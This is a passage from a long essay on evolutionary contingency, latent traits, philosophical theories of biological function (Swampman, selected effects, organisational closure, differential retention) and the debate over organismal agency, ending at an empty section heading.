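Leon and colleagues later found a more complicated history. They added a single copy of the new arrangement, as in the first citrate users, and measured how well the altered bacteria competed against otherwise similar ones. The arrangement gave an advantage of about 2 per cent in the strain where the trait arose. In the original ancestor the advantage was about 1 per cent, close to the smallest difference they could detect. But the arrangement was harmful in 11 of 23 strains from the generations in between, and in five of those 11 it lowered fitness by more than 20 per cent.

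So the ability to use citrate would probably have given even the ancestor a slight advantage, but early in the experiment, mutations that improved growth on glucose were spreading much faster and would have driven a citrate user out. Selection for other things then changed some lineages so that taking in citrate harmed them. A weak citrate user could last long enough to improve only after competition had slowed and further mutations, also selected for other reasons, had removed the harm. *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation* identifies one earlier mutation that helped it survive. That mutation improved growth on acetate and had nothing to do with citrate in the medium.

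### Was the delay an accident of the method?

Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016), in *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection*, argued that the trait had been slow to evolve because of how Lenski's laboratory grew the bacteria. They grew *E. coli* on citrate alone, or on citrate plus just enough glucose or glycerol for about six generations of growth, and left the cultures for a week or more at a time. They obtained 46 independent citrate users. The first mutations took as few as 12 generations, and efficient users appeared within 100. Six of the 46 came from Lenski's own starting strain, after nine weeks. Only a strain lacking the *citT* gene produced none. In the four mutants they sequenced, the same kind of rearrangement as in the long experiment had switched *citT* on.

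A result from Blount and colleagues helps explain the difference. Their engineered citrate user did not start growing on citrate until more than 60 hours after the glucose ran out, and then grew only irregularly. Lenski's laboratory transfers the bacteria every 24 hours, so a weak citrate user has little time to use its new ability in the long experiment, but has several days each week in the other one. In *Reinterpreting Long-Term Evolution Experiments*, Roth and Maisnier-Patin therefore suggested that intermittent selection might account for the delay that Lenski's group had attributed to historical contingency.

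Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018), in *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, replied briefly that the new mutants had required "prolonged, intense, and focused selection". The challengers Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, object that Lenski and others treat their results as irrelevant. They also blame Lenski's choice of strain, which has a broken gene and cannot recapture succinate unless a further mutation bypasses the defect. They think all twelve populations would probably have gained the trait quickly if Lenski had used the other common laboratory strain.

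Minnich and Hovde support this by estimating the chance of switching on *citT* at about 10⁻⁵ and the chance of the further mutation at about 10⁻⁹, or 10⁻¹⁴ for both. By their count, about 10¹⁴ cells had lived by the time the trait appeared, so the long wait would need no special history to explain it. But multiplying the chances treats the two changes as if they had to occur together. Weak citrate users existed for some 1,500 generations before strong ones took over, and the second mutation could occur in any of them. Allowing for this would shorten the expected wait, which makes the actual delay harder to explain by rarity alone.

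The challengers have shown that the trait is not hard for *E. coli* to evolve when selection for it is strong and steady. Their results don't explain why later clones produced citrate users in the replays and earlier clones did not, since Blount grew them all under the same conditions. They also don't explain why switching on *citT* harmed so many intermediate strains. The trait seems to have depended on history under Lenski's daily schedule, and that history would probably have mattered much less under a different one.

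### Abilities that nobody selected

Citrate use needed a mutation before the old transporter could take on its new role. Other parts already have properties that could be useful in a new role. Many crystallins, the proteins that bend light in the lens of the eye, began as enzymes. In ducks, one of the main lens proteins is the enzyme lactate dehydrogenase, and the same gene produces it for both uses. An enzyme that happens to be stable and clear when tightly packed could serve in a lens even though selection had favoured it only for speeding up a chemical reaction.

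Such side properties seem to be common in enzymes. Payne and Wagner (2014), in *Latent phenotypes pervade gene regulatory circuits*, cite an analysis of 1,081 *E. coli* enzymes in which 37 per cent could speed up some reaction besides their main one. But such examples come from enzymes that someone thought to test. Gould and Vrba had no count of unselected abilities, and the biologist Andreas Wagner's group has used computers to try to make one.

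The group's main subject is metabolism, the network of chemical reactions by which a cell turns food into its own substance. A whole organism's network draws on thousands of known reactions, far too many to try in every combination, so in 2013 Barve and Wagner sampled the possibilities. A computer starts with a network that can sustain a cell on one food and repeatedly swaps one reaction for another, rejecting any swap that destroys this ability. After many swaps, the network may share little else with the original. The resulting networks could usually sustain a cell on other foods too, although the procedure did not select for this.

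Hosseini and Wagner (2016), in *The potential for non-adaptive origins of evolutionary innovations in central carbon metabolism*, avoided sampling by taking a smaller system, the 51 reactions at the centre of *E. coli*'s metabolism. Each reaction can be present or absent, so there are 2⁵¹ possible networks, or about 10¹⁵. They used predictions for every network on each of ten foods. The prediction assumes a steady state, in which the cell makes each internal substance as fast as it uses it up. If **v** lists the rates of the reactions, and each entry in the table *S* gives how many molecules of a substance a reaction makes or uses, this means

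*S***v** = 0.

A network can sustain a cell on a food if some set of rates satisfies this condition and yields 13 substances the cell needs for growth.

The share of networks that could live on a given food ranged from about one in a million for glucose to one in a hundred million for acetate. But networks that could live on one food could usually live on another. Of those that could live on glucose, 95 per cent could live on at least one other food. Those that could live on acetate could live on an average of more than five of the other nine foods. The exception was α-ketoglutarate, because only 38 per cent of the networks that could live on it could live on any other food.

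These extra abilities may have come from spare reactions in the network. Hosseini and Wagner tested this with networks that could not lose any reaction and still live on the chosen food. Of the 161 such networks for glucose, 154 could also live on another food, compared with only 16 of 76 for acetate and 80 of 970 for α-ketoglutarate. The reactions needed for one food are therefore sometimes enough for another, but in other cases the extra ability depends largely on spare reactions.

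Some of this is less surprising than it sounds. Every network that could live on fructose could also live on glucose, but the two sugars are very similar. The count also gives every possible network equal weight, although evolution reaches some far more often than others. Hosseini and Wagner say that they are studying potential rather than history. The model also assumes that a network can use any reaction it contains. The bacteria in Lenski's flasks always had the gene for the citrate transporter, but it was switched off in air. A real cell may therefore need a mutation before it can use an ability that the model predicts.

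Payne and Wagner studied gene regulation in a model of three genes that switch one another on and off. Each gene has a table giving its response to the eight possible states of the three genes, so a circuit has 24 entries and there are 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, possible circuits. They defined a circuit's function as settling into a particular pattern of activity from a particular starting pattern, then looked for further patterns that the circuit produced from other starting points. Among circuits with a single function, 88 per cent had at least one such latent pattern if the function was to stay in the starting state, and 61 per cent if it was to move to a different one. The model treats each gene as either on or off, so these percentages are not estimates for real cells.

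However, latent traits do evolve in living bacteria. Freund, Vasse and Velicer (2021), in *Hidden paths to endless forms most wonderful*, studied populations of the soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* that had spent 40 two-week cycles spreading across laboratory plates without exposure to a virus. When the researchers exposed 72 of these populations to one, the virus multiplied less on average than it did in their ancestors, and it did not reduce growth in some populations. Populations from the same conditions often differed widely from one another. Selection could not have favoured any of these changes as a defence against viruses, because the populations had evolved without them.

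Together with the models, this makes it plausible that organisms carry many unused capacities that arose as by-products. Gould and Vrba's claim that such by-products are the *main* source of new abilities is much harder to test. Testing it would require knowing how often lineages put by-products to use, and how often new abilities came instead from traits that were already useful.

### If life began again

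Gould thought accidents mattered on the largest scale too. In *Wonderful Life* (1989) he imagined rewinding the tape of life and letting it run again, and he doubted that "anything like Homo sapiens would ever evolve again". According to the 2018 review by Blount and colleagues, he was not consistent about whether the replay would start from exactly the same conditions or slightly different ones.

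The review surveyed 51 laboratory studies, covering 17 species, that bear on one version or the other. Populations that started out identical usually improved in similar ways, but the traits behind the improvement differed more, and the genes differed more still. Lenski's twelve populations all evolved faster growth and larger cells. They often acquired mutations in the same genes, but rarely the same change in the DNA.

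Populations that start out different can also evolve to become similar. In one experiment, researchers took a clone from each of the twelve populations after 2,000 generations on glucose and used it to found three new populations on a different sugar, maltose. The clones varied greatly in how well they grew on maltose at first, but after 1,000 generations their descendants were much more alike. In other experiments, the effects of earlier evolution were more persistent, especially when the lineages had been separated for longer.

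Many separate lineages have evolved similar solutions to the same problem, which is called convergence. *Evolution*, a paper whose subtitle calls evolution predictable, cites the rotary motor that drives bacterial flagella, because archaea, another major group of microbes, evolved their own motor independently. But a list of such cases is weak evidence of how common convergence is unless someone also counts the lineages that met the same problem and solved it differently or not at all. For example, woodpeckers and aye-ayes, which are lemurs, both dig grubs out of dead wood, but a woodpecker uses its beak, while an aye-aye gnaws the wood and hooks out the grub with a long finger.

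Whether this counts as the same outcome depends on how one describes it. Evolution looks repeatable here if the outcome is described as an animal that feeds on grubs in wood, but not if the description includes a beak. Short experiments with close relatives can't show that Gould was wrong about his example, a single species at the end of an extremely long history, but they do count against the broader suggestion that replays would have little in common. *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* explains one reason both patterns occur. Earlier mutations affect later evolution to the extent that mutations change one another's effects, as they did with citrate.

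### From useful structure to behaviour

The maltose populations reached similar levels of fitness from different starting points, which resembles the plasticity that Nagel looked for in goal-directed systems. But nothing in the populations represented a target level or measured their distance from it. It was enough that bacteria that grew better on maltose left more descendants. A repeatable result in evolution is therefore poor evidence that evolution has a goal.

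Most of these experiments do not concern organisms with goals either. The EQU programs did useful calculations but did not choose between ways of getting a correct answer, and a bacterium that can feed on citrate need not swim towards it. The experiments explain how complicated and useful structure can come from unplanned steps. A goal-directed animal needs plenty of such structure, but so do parts that have no goals, such as the lens of an eye.

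Grabowski, Bryson and colleagues (2013), in *A Case Study of the De Novo Evolution*, evolved self-copying programs in environments where good decisions required information about past experience. Programs in one population evolved a way to count their own steps, although counting was only indirectly related to fitness. An animal could use a step counter to judge how far it had come from its nest. A counter could also control a fixed routine, such as turning after every tenth step, which would not require representing a destination.

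## Does a trait's history decide what it is for?

An ordinary heart has a function on every account. Selection favoured earlier hearts for pumping, pumping explains how the blood circulates, and the heart and the rest of the body maintain each other. The accounts differ on traits that have the right organisation but were not selected for what they now do.

### A heart without ancestors

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning struck a swamp and, by chance, assembled a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of him. The duplicate, known as Swampman, has a heart that moves blood round his body just as Davidson's did, but no earlier heart helped produce it.

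On the causal-role account, the function of Swampman's heart is to pump, because pumping explains how his blood circulates. Defenders of the organisational account can agree, since his heart keeps his body alive and his body keeps his heart alive. On the selected-effects account, his heart has no function at all. Millikan had accepted this consequence in *Language, Thought and Other Biological Categories* (1984), before Davidson told his story. She considered an accidental double of a person and concluded that, strictly speaking, it would have no heart, liver or brain, because it would have the wrong history.

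Philosophers have argued more about Swampman's mind than about his heart. Teleosemantics is the view that what a mental state represents depends on its function. If functions come only from a history of selection or learning, Swampman has no beliefs when he walks out of the swamp, even though he talks exactly as Davidson would. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* mentions an informal survey of philosophers in which this implication was their main reason for not accepting teleosemantics.

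Peters (2014) reports in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism* that some defenders of teleosemantics reply that Swampman is fictitious and their theory is about real organisms. Papineau treats teleosemantics as a scientific reduction and thinks Swampman is "not even the start of an objection" to it. Millikan's comparison with water shows why someone might say this. A story about a liquid that looks and tastes like water but is chemically different does not refute the claim that water is H₂O.

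This reply works against anyone who relies only on the oddness of the verdict, but it doesn't show that history belongs in the definition. Real animals have both the history and the present organisation, so it isn't obvious which one corresponds to H₂O. Chemists settled on H₂O because it explains how water behaves. The present structure of Swampman's heart explains how it behaves, and a cardiologist could treat him without knowing about the lightning. His lack of history matters only in explaining why he has a heart, which is a matter of luck.

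If Swampman had children, Buller's weak version of the selected-effects account would give their hearts a function straight away, because their father's heart kept him alive long enough to have them. On the strong version, their hearts would have no function until selection had favoured them over some alternative.

### The first useful mutation

Swampman is imaginary, but every trait that arises by mutation has a first bearer. Suppose a mutation gives one fish a scent receptor that responds to pike, which its relatives cannot smell, and the fish escapes several pike as a result.

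On the organisational account, detecting pike is already a function of the receptor. Mossio and Saborido (2016), in *Functions, organization and etiology*, allow for functions that a trait performs only once in the history of life. Detecting pike also counts as a function on Bigelow and Pargetter's view, which defines a function as a propensity that aids survival. On the selected-effects account, the receptor is useful to this fish by accident, and detecting pike can become its function only in the fish's descendants.

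Hundertmark and colleagues defend this verdict, according to *Rethinking Functions*, which itself argues that functions are contributions to an organism's goals. They point out that new traits usually arise by small changes to old ones and can inherit their functions. So the mutant receptor would still be for smelling, though not for smelling pike. They accept that a trait has no function if it is so new that selection has never favoured it.

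This does little to weaken the selected-effects account as an explanation of how the receptor spreads, because the receptor spreads by detecting pike whether or not we call that its function from the start. The account is harder to accept if an infection stops the receptor from responding to pike. Something seems to have gone wrong with the fish, but on this account the receptor has not failed at anything it was supposed to do. The organisational account also has difficulty here, because it identifies malfunctions by comparing an individual with others of its class, and no other fish has this receptor. Its defenders could perhaps compare the fish with itself before the infection.

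A trait can also be new in a line of descent without being new in the population. Okasha (2022), in *Function in the Light of Frequency-Dependent Selection*, gives the example of *Daphnia*, small freshwater crustaceans. In some species, juveniles that detect chemicals from predators grow "neck-teeth", which make them less likely to be eaten. If an individual's direct ancestors never met the chemicals, it may be the first in its line to grow them. Okasha would therefore look for selection in the whole ancestral population. This is a sensible change, but it weakens the idea that a trait has its function because of what it did in the individual's own ancestors.

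### The first glide

When a trait is first coopted, its history does not yet include selection for its new use. Suppose selection had favoured feathers only for warmth, and a small dinosaur then jumped from a branch to escape a predator and survived because its feathers slowed its fall. On the selected-effects account, its feathers would still be only for warmth. Gliding would become one of their functions once selection had favoured or maintained them for gliding.

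It is hard to say when that would be. Christie, Brusse and colleagues observe in *Are biological traits explained by their ‘selected effect’ functions?* that defenders of the account have paid surprisingly little attention to how much selection a function requires. On Griffiths's definition, even a very weak effect on fitness counts if a model must include it to predict how common the trait will be. Kingsbury likewise holds that any degree of selection is enough.

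Suppose one animal in ten has longer feathers, and gliding gives these animals 1 per cent more offspring. If offspring inherit their parents' feathers, selection raises the share of long-feathered animals from 10 per cent to about 10.09 per cent in one generation. In a population of a thousand, chance alone would typically change the share by about ten times as much as selection does. Kingsbury's rule seems to make gliding a function at this point, even though chance explains most of the change in how common long feathers are. Some philosophers instead say that functions come in degrees, but then there is no exact point at which gliding became a function.

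The organisational account has the opposite problem. Mossio and Saborido say it doesn't matter how often or for how long a trait has its effect. A single lucky fall could then give feathers the function of slowing falls, which is hardly more plausible than saying that noses are for holding up glasses. Bigelow and Pargetter's view is more plausible here, because it requires the trait to have a standing tendency to help the animal in its natural habitat. Feathers that regularly helped an animal escape by gliding would meet this requirement even before any selection for gliding.

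### Does the organisational account need history after all?

Some traits help an animal reproduce but do not help keep it alive, such as sperm and the calls greylag geese use to stop their young from trying to fly too soon. Saborido and colleagues accounted for such traits by treating parent and offspring together as one larger self-maintaining system. Artiga and Martínez argue in *The Organizational Account of Function is an Etiological Account of Function* that this turns the organisational account into a historical one.

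Artiga and Martínez consider the semen of one living donkey. It may help to produce a foal, but it doesn't help to produce or maintain itself, which the organisational account seems to require for it to have a function. Earlier semen helped to produce it by enabling the donkey's ancestors to breed. So this semen has a function because semen helped those ancestors reproduce, the same kind of fact that gives a wing its function on a historical account. One could avoid this conclusion by counting all the semen in the lineage as one scattered object that maintains itself, but Artiga and Martínez call that "outlandish".

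Artiga and Martínez then extend the argument to hearts. Donkey hearts also helped the lineage to continue, and the lineage produced more hearts. Artiga and Martínez see no principled reason why hearts should not get their function from the lineage if semen does.

Mossio and Saborido reply that this misunderstands what they mean by closure. The heart sustains the lungs, which a moment later sustain the heart. Strictly, this is a chain of events in time, and it becomes a circle only if we treat the earlier and later heart as the same and ignore the order of events. They do the same across generations, matching the pattern of dependence in the parent with that in its offspring. A trait's function depends on its place in that pattern, and the trait's contribution can lie in the past, present or future.

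This answers the objection that the account is purely backward-looking. The first sperm ever to fertilise an egg could have had a function on this view, provided the offspring went on to make sperm of its own. But Mossio and Saborido have to treat a father's semen and his son's as the same trait when assigning functions, which is much harder to accept than that this evening's heart is the same one that was beating this morning. Since reproduction connects the father's semen to the son's, the account still relies on descent, even if it doesn't rely on past success.

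The argument is weaker when extended to hearts. A defender of the organisational account could say that a trait gets its function from the smallest system that it helps maintain and that maintains it in turn. For a heart that system is one body, and for semen it is at least two generations. Even if Artiga and Martínez are right, they have not shown that functions require selection. Their definition of a historical account requires only that the trait contributed to the fitness of the organism's ancestors, so the organisational account would be close to Buller's weak version.

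### When a trait's value depends on its rivals

Selected-effects theorists often claim, as a special strength of their view, that a trait's function explains why the trait exists. Christie and colleagues argue that this holds only if the trait's advantage stays much the same as the trait spreads. Their example is the Gouldian finch of northern Australia. Red-headed birds have higher levels of testosterone and drive black-headed birds away from nest holes. But red-heads also fight one another, which leaves them less time and energy for their young. In the wild, black-heads outnumber red-heads by about three to one.

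The Hawk-Dove game, a standard model, shows how this can happen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a nest hole adds 2 units of reproductive success and losing a fight takes away 8. Two red-heads fight with equal chances of winning, so each averages (2 − 8)/2 = −3. A red-head that meets a black-head takes the hole and gains 2, while the black-head gains nothing. Two black-heads share and gain 1 each. If *p* is the share of red-heads, a red-head gains 2 − 5*p* on average and a black-head gains 1 − *p*.

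| Share of red-heads | Average gain, red-head | Average gain, black-head |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 50% | −0.5 | 0.5 |

Red-heads increase when they are rare and decrease when they are common, so the population settles at 25 per cent red-heads. On the selected-effects account, the function of their aggression is to win nest holes. Christie and colleagues object that this doesn't explain why only a quarter of the birds are aggressive. On the same account, the aggression could even have no function. If the population began with only red-heads and a few black-heads arrived, red-heads would do worse than black-heads until they fell to 25 per cent, so selection would have produced the final mixture without ever favouring red-heads.

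Okasha replies that a trait's function is only ever part of its explanation. Even in the simplest case, a full explanation must also mention the trait's genetic basis and the alternatives available to selection. He thinks it is enough that someone who knew the whole history could work out the function from it, even if different histories can give a trait the same function. For the population that began with only red-heads, he points to what maintains them once the mixture is stable. The numbers above support this, because if red-heads gained only 1 from meeting a black-head, their average would be 1 − 4*p*, which is below the black-heads' 1 − *p* at every frequency, and selection would eliminate them.

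The philosopher Justin Garson also thinks selection is part of the explanation, but in his view a trait's function only has to help explain why some members of a population have the trait. In the ruff, a wading bird, about 1 per cent of males look like females. Selection can keep such a form rare, and its unusual features still have functions.

Dewey, in *Pressing Christie, Brusse, et al.'s Objection*, asks why, in that case, we should single out the helpful effects. The harm from fighting is as important as the nest holes in explaining how many red-heads there are. A reasonable answer is that winning nest holes explains why there are any red-heads, while the harm from fighting explains why there aren't more. Someone who asks what the aggression is for presumably wants to know why there is any.

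This answer works less well when a trait's success depends on conditions in which it has no benefit. Christie and colleagues compare two strategies in an environment where good and bad years are equally likely. One yields 1 in a good year and 0.5 in a bad one, an average of 0.75. The other yields 0.71 every year. Over one good year and one bad year, the first multiplies its numbers by 0.5 and the second by about 0.504, so the steadier strategy wins despite its lower average. Some desert plants hedge similarly by spreading germination over several years. The years in which delaying helps do not explain their success on their own. But a selected-effects theorist could say that the delay's function is to reduce the risk of losing every seed in a drought, which is an effect across good and bad years.

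Okasha thinks a different case is more damaging. Male side-blotched lizards in California have three mating strategies. Aggressive orange-throated males outcompete blue-throated ones, blue-throated males outcompete yellow-throated "sneakers", and the sneakers outcompete orange-throated males, so each type keeps increasing and decreasing in turn. At any time, most males use a strategy that is not the best available. Okasha doubts that these strategies have functions, but on the selected-effects account they do, because selection has favoured each of them at some time. Requiring a trait to be useful now, as Schwartz's version does in a looser form, could make its function appear and disappear during the cycle.

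It isn't clear that Okasha is right about the lizards. A biologist could reasonably say that an orange-throated male's aggression is for holding a territory, even in a year when sneakers do better. But that judgement seems to rest on what the aggression does for the male, which the current state of the cycle doesn't change.

### Selection within a lifetime

Standard selected-effects definitions of function require copying, but neurons do not reproduce. Garson therefore proposes a broader account that also counts differential retention, in which an activity can become a trait's function by making the trait last longer than its rivals in the same population. If one synapse outlasts another because of what it does, that activity is its function. Trial-and-error learning can also create functions. Suppose a baby finds that a piercing cry brings its father more reliably than a softer one, and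 so keeps using it. On Garson's account, the piercing cry now has the function of attracting the father's attention, even though nothing was copied.

His main argument is that retention, like reproduction, explains how an effect can help account for the presence of the thing that produces it, and also allows for malfunction. If retention is enough to give a trait a function, some of Swampman's synapses would gain functions once he began to learn, but his heart would still have none.

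Critics object that many things outlast others without their traits being for anything. Hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones, but resisting erosion is not what their hardness is for. Garson first replied that selection needs a population whose members affect one another's chances, and that scattered rocks don't do this. Neander pointed out that rocks in a pile grind each other down. When Garson added that each member must interact with many others, the philosophers Peter Schulte and Brandon Conley offered a rockfall and a rock tumbler as cases where rocks do. Garson now requires members of a population to affect one another through their use of a common resource. This excludes the rocks, because a rock that grinds down its neighbour isn't using anything the neighbour needs.

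Bourrat (2021) would rather accept that the rocks have functions and treat them as an uninteresting case. Conley thinks the extension is unnecessary, because a synapse can have one of Millikan's derived functions, which it gets from the inherited mechanism that produced it. Garson answers that requiring copying doesn't exclude everything it should either. He cites an imaginary machine that clones ball bearings when they fall into certain gaps. Smooth ones fall in more often and so multiply, but nobody would say their smoothness has a function.

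Another critic, Harriet Fagerberg, objects that the general account can give one trait conflicting functions. The brain's reward system may have evolved to make people seek food and sex, and then learned to make them seek cocaine instead. Garson accepts this and points out that the traditional account has the same consequence when selection among individuals conflicts with selection among groups.

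Garson's examples come from brains, behaviour, ecosystems and social institutions, but his definition can also be applied to trained networks. It fits best when engineers prune a network by deleting the weights that contribute least, since the remaining weights are there because of what they did. Reinforcement learning resembles the baby's cry, because it makes rewarded responses more likely at the expense of others. Ordinary gradient descent fits less well, since it adjusts all the weights and none outlasts another. Millikan's derived functions might cover that case, because engineers use the algorithm to produce networks that do a task. On the causal-role account, a part has a function whenever it helps to explain what the network can do, however it got there, but on the organisational account it has none, because the network does not maintain itself. Even if a part has a function on one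 of these accounts, it does not follow that the network has a goal.

### What would count for either side

Garson wants a definition that fits how biologists use the word "function". The most useful evidence would therefore come from cases where biologists learn something new about a trait's past while its present role stays the same. If they stopped calling that role the trait's function, this would favour the historical view. If they changed only their explanation of the trait's origin, this would favour a view based on present organisation. The answer may differ between fields, since anatomists often assign functions without knowing what selection favoured.

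The organisational account still needs a way of grouping individuals that does not rely on ancestry. Selected-effects theorists need to say how much selection it takes to give a trait a function, and whether a strategy keeps its function while selection is removing it. Their case would be stronger if knowing a trait's history regularly led biologists to features they would otherwise have missed, such as heat-retaining details in feathers that now serve for flight. Researchers could test this with Lenski's frozen bacteria by measuring what an altered gene did for its bearers at each stage, then checking whether that history helps them predict anything about the living cells that they could not predict from the cells' present chemistry.

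## Does calling organisms agents explain anything more?

Some biologists and philosophers think that organisms, including salmon, oak trees and bacteria, are agents that do things for purposes of their own. They think that describing how a salmon's nose and memory work, and what selection favoured in its ancestors, does not fully explain why it swims home. Their critics reply that calling an organism an agent only gives a new name to what selection and mechanism already explain.

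### What the agency view claims

In *Organisms, Agency, and Evolution* (2015), the philosopher Denis Walsh set out an influential version of the view that organisms are agents. He was criticizing the Modern Synthesis, the mid-twentieth-century theory that combined Darwin's ideas with genetics. It describes evolution as change in the genes of a population, and Walsh objects that this gives organisms little role beyond carrying genes. He thinks organisms pursue goals and adjust their growth and behaviour to the opportunities around them, and that adaptive evolution happens partly because they do.

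If a landslide blocks a river, salmon that cannot get past it may breed in the next river along, where their young grow up in different water and selection favours different traits. Biologists have long recognised effects like this. Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026), an essay by the science writer Philip Ball, describes "behavioral drive", in which animals take up a new habitat or food, such as a plant that no gene directs them to try, and so change the selection that acts on their descendants.

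Walsh thinks the goal helps to explain such episodes. The mechanism explains how the salmon moved, while the goal explains why they did something that let them breed, and why they would probably have done something else if the landslide had left a gap. Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, note that Walsh wanted to show that such explanations could not be reduced to mechanism. They think he managed to defend only the weaker claim that the two kinds of explanation are compatible.

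In 2022 Walsh and the biologists Sonia Sultan and Armin Moczek defined biological agency as a living system's capacity to help keep itself going, by adjusting its own structures and activities to the conditions it meets. They said that agency could fill three gaps that a focus on genes had left: what determines an organism's traits, what it inherits, and where new traits come from. *Daphnia* that grow neck-teeth only when they detect predators illustrate the first gap, since the same genes can produce either body. As for inheritance, parents can pass on chemical marks on their DNA and surroundings that they have altered. And an organism may respond to new conditions with a new form before any mutation makes that form hereditary. (*Explanatory gaps in evolutionary theory* traces the idea of such gaps to a 2019 paper by Laland and colleagues, who also wanted to extend the standard theory.)

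### A bacterium's reasons

Potter and Mitchell's *Naturalising Agent Causation* (2022) is the most detailed attempt to say what an agent is. They ask when it is right to say that an organism, and not merely one of its parts, caused something. They give eight criteria, which organisms can meet to different degrees. Some are easy to meet, such as lasting for a while and staying out of equilibrium with the surroundings. Others concern acting for reasons.

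Potter and Mitchell give the example of a bacterium that swims up a gradient of food. A chain running from receptor to signal to motor controls the swimming, but the cell's metabolic state changes how the chain responds, and the cell also responds to temperature, acidity and the concentration of dissolved substances. The chain looks simple in experiments because experimenters hold the rest of the cell's condition constant. Potter and Mitchell conclude that the whole cell, rather than any single pathway, causes the swimming. The cell also has a reason to swim, in their sense, because the food molecule *means* something good to it. Approaching that molecule helped earlier bacteria persist, which is why this one responds to it this way.

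They argue that such meanings can be real causes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a neuron fires whenever it receives at least ten pulses within 20 milliseconds, and it has just received twelve. It would still have fired with one pulse fewer, or with one pulse shifted by a millisecond. It fired because the count reached ten, and many other arrangements of pulses and molecules would also have made it fire. So the cause seems to be the broader pattern rather than the exact state of the molecules.

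That is convincing, but it also applies to a smoke alarm, which responds to the density of smoke wherever the individual particles are. In Potter and Mitchell's account, the neuron differs because selection and learning set it up to respond to that pattern. This is close to what selected-effects theorists say about function. It makes selection the source of the organism's reasons, so it is hard to see how the account fills a gap left by explanations based on selection.

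### DiFrisco and Gawne's objections

DiFrisco and Gawne (2025), in *Biological agency*, call agency "a concept without a research program". They accept that organisms behave in goal-directed ways, but they regard this behaviour as something for biologists to explain, so it can't also be the explanation. Saying that a wound heals because the body is an agent whose goal is to heal would not help a doctor understand why some wounds fail to close. Biologists explain healing by the signals that control clotting, inflammation and the growth of new cells, and they explain the strength and timing of those signals by natural selection.

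On this view, an organism's "goals" are outcomes that raised its ancestors' inclusive fitness. To show that agency is something more, its defenders would need organisms whose goals differ from the ones selection gave them. Insects that lay their eggs on panes of glass or car bonnets, where the eggs have no chance, do not seem to qualify. They seem to mistake these surfaces for water, and they tend to lay on such surfaces only because it used to lead to surviving young. DiFrisco and Gawne make an exception for people, who can invent goals such as winning at a sport and tell an investigator about them.

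They also object to Sultan and her colleagues' definition of a goal as a state that a system reliably reaches or keeps through adaptive responses. It is unclear what "adaptive" means here unless it means favoured by selection. Male antechinuses, small Australian marsupials, mate so frantically that they develop anaemia and liver damage and die soon afterwards. Males that experimenters keep away from females live longer. This behaviour is harmful if judged by the animal's own welfare, but biologists have to count offspring to find out whether it is adaptive.

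DiFrisco and Gawne answer that when context matters, as it does for the bacterium whose metabolism alters its response to food, biologists simply include more of the context in the mechanism. Biologists already do this for influences that run from a whole to its parts. The voltage across a neuron's membrane opens and closes protein channels, which in turn change the voltage, but nobody concludes that the voltage is an agent. A biologist can likewise measure a bacterium's metabolic state and add it to the model.

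They think that no one can test the claim that the *whole* organism is the cause. An experimenter can remove a protein from a yeast cell or change its temperature, and see what follows. But almost all anyone can do to the entire cell is move it, squash it or destroy it, which affects everything at once. Any more precise experiment changes some part or property, and so becomes an ordinary study of mechanism. Nor can anyone remove an organism's agency, leave the rest alone, and see whether its wounds still heal.

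These are good arguments against treating agency as an extra cause. But DiFrisco and Gawne overstate their alternative when they say that goal-directedness in simple organisms is nothing other than adaptation. A polar bear's white coat is an adaptation, but it isn't goal-directed. The difference between goal-directed adaptations and others must lie in how they work, and selection alone doesn't explain that difference. DiFrisco and Gawne explain it by feedback, but they then face the old problem of saying which feedback systems have goals.

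### Is agency a theory or a phenomenon?

Ball argues in *A response to ‘Biological agency’* that DiFrisco and Gawne make a category error by treating agency as a rival theory, when it is a phenomenon with its own mechanisms. He argues that nobody objects to photosynthesis on the grounds that it explains nothing beyond the absorption of light and the movement of electrons. He had compared agency with immunity and metabolism in an earlier survey for the John Templeton Foundation (2023). He agrees that some supporters of agency have claimed too much for it.

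Ball also thinks that selection explains less than DiFrisco and Gawne suppose. We can tell from it that foxes chase hares and that hares run away, but not which way a hare will turn, or whether a hungry fox will decide that a hare is too far off to chase. Those things depend on the animals' condition, their experience and the ground they are running over. Selection produced animals with goals, but saying so doesn't explain how they pursue those goals, just as saying that selection favoured eyes doesn't explain how vision works.

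This is a good reply to anyone who thinks selection is explanation enough. But DiFrisco and Gawne explain the rest by mechanism, and Ball accepts their first objection by treating agency as a phenomenon. The remaining disagreement is whether agency is a single phenomenon. Photosynthesis is a useful category because plants that do it use much the same chemistry. It is much less clear that a fox chasing a hare has enough in common with a white blood cell chasing a bacterium for one theory to cover both. (Ball writes "phage" rather than "white blood cell", but a bacteriophage is a virus that drifts and cannot chase anything.) Okasha had a similar doubt about salmon that find their streams and salamanders that regrow their limbs.

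In Quanta Magazine, Sultan replies that DiFrisco and Gawne misunderstood the proposal, which involves nothing "spooky" and attributes neither desires nor intentions to organisms. She regards the claim that agency is widespread as a testable hypothesis. Her reply answers the suspicion of mysticism, which DiFrisco repeats in the same essay when he suggests that some people use the ambiguity of the word to hint at a "quasi-spiritual reality". It does not yet answer the complaint about predictions, because showing that organisms adjust themselves to their conditions would not distinguish her view from his. Also in the essay, Okasha remarks that "agency" often seems to be a fancy synonym for plasticity, an organism's ability to respond differently in different conditions, which biologists have always known about.

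By July 2026 neither side had persuaded the other, but the defenders had conceded a lot. Ball wrote that there was no proper theory of agency. Mitchell said a key question was what the concept gives biologists that they could not get without it, and Potter proposed starting with ways to measure the different dimensions of agency.

Some evidence suggests that the idea of agency can be useful even without a theory. In *Ep 100* (2023) of the podcast Big Biology, the hosts, who are biologists, said that talking to their guests about information and agency had changed how they approach stress in animals. But they were unsure whether to credit the idea of agency or just that of information. And a concept can suggest good experiments without explaining their results.

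### Treating something as if it had goals

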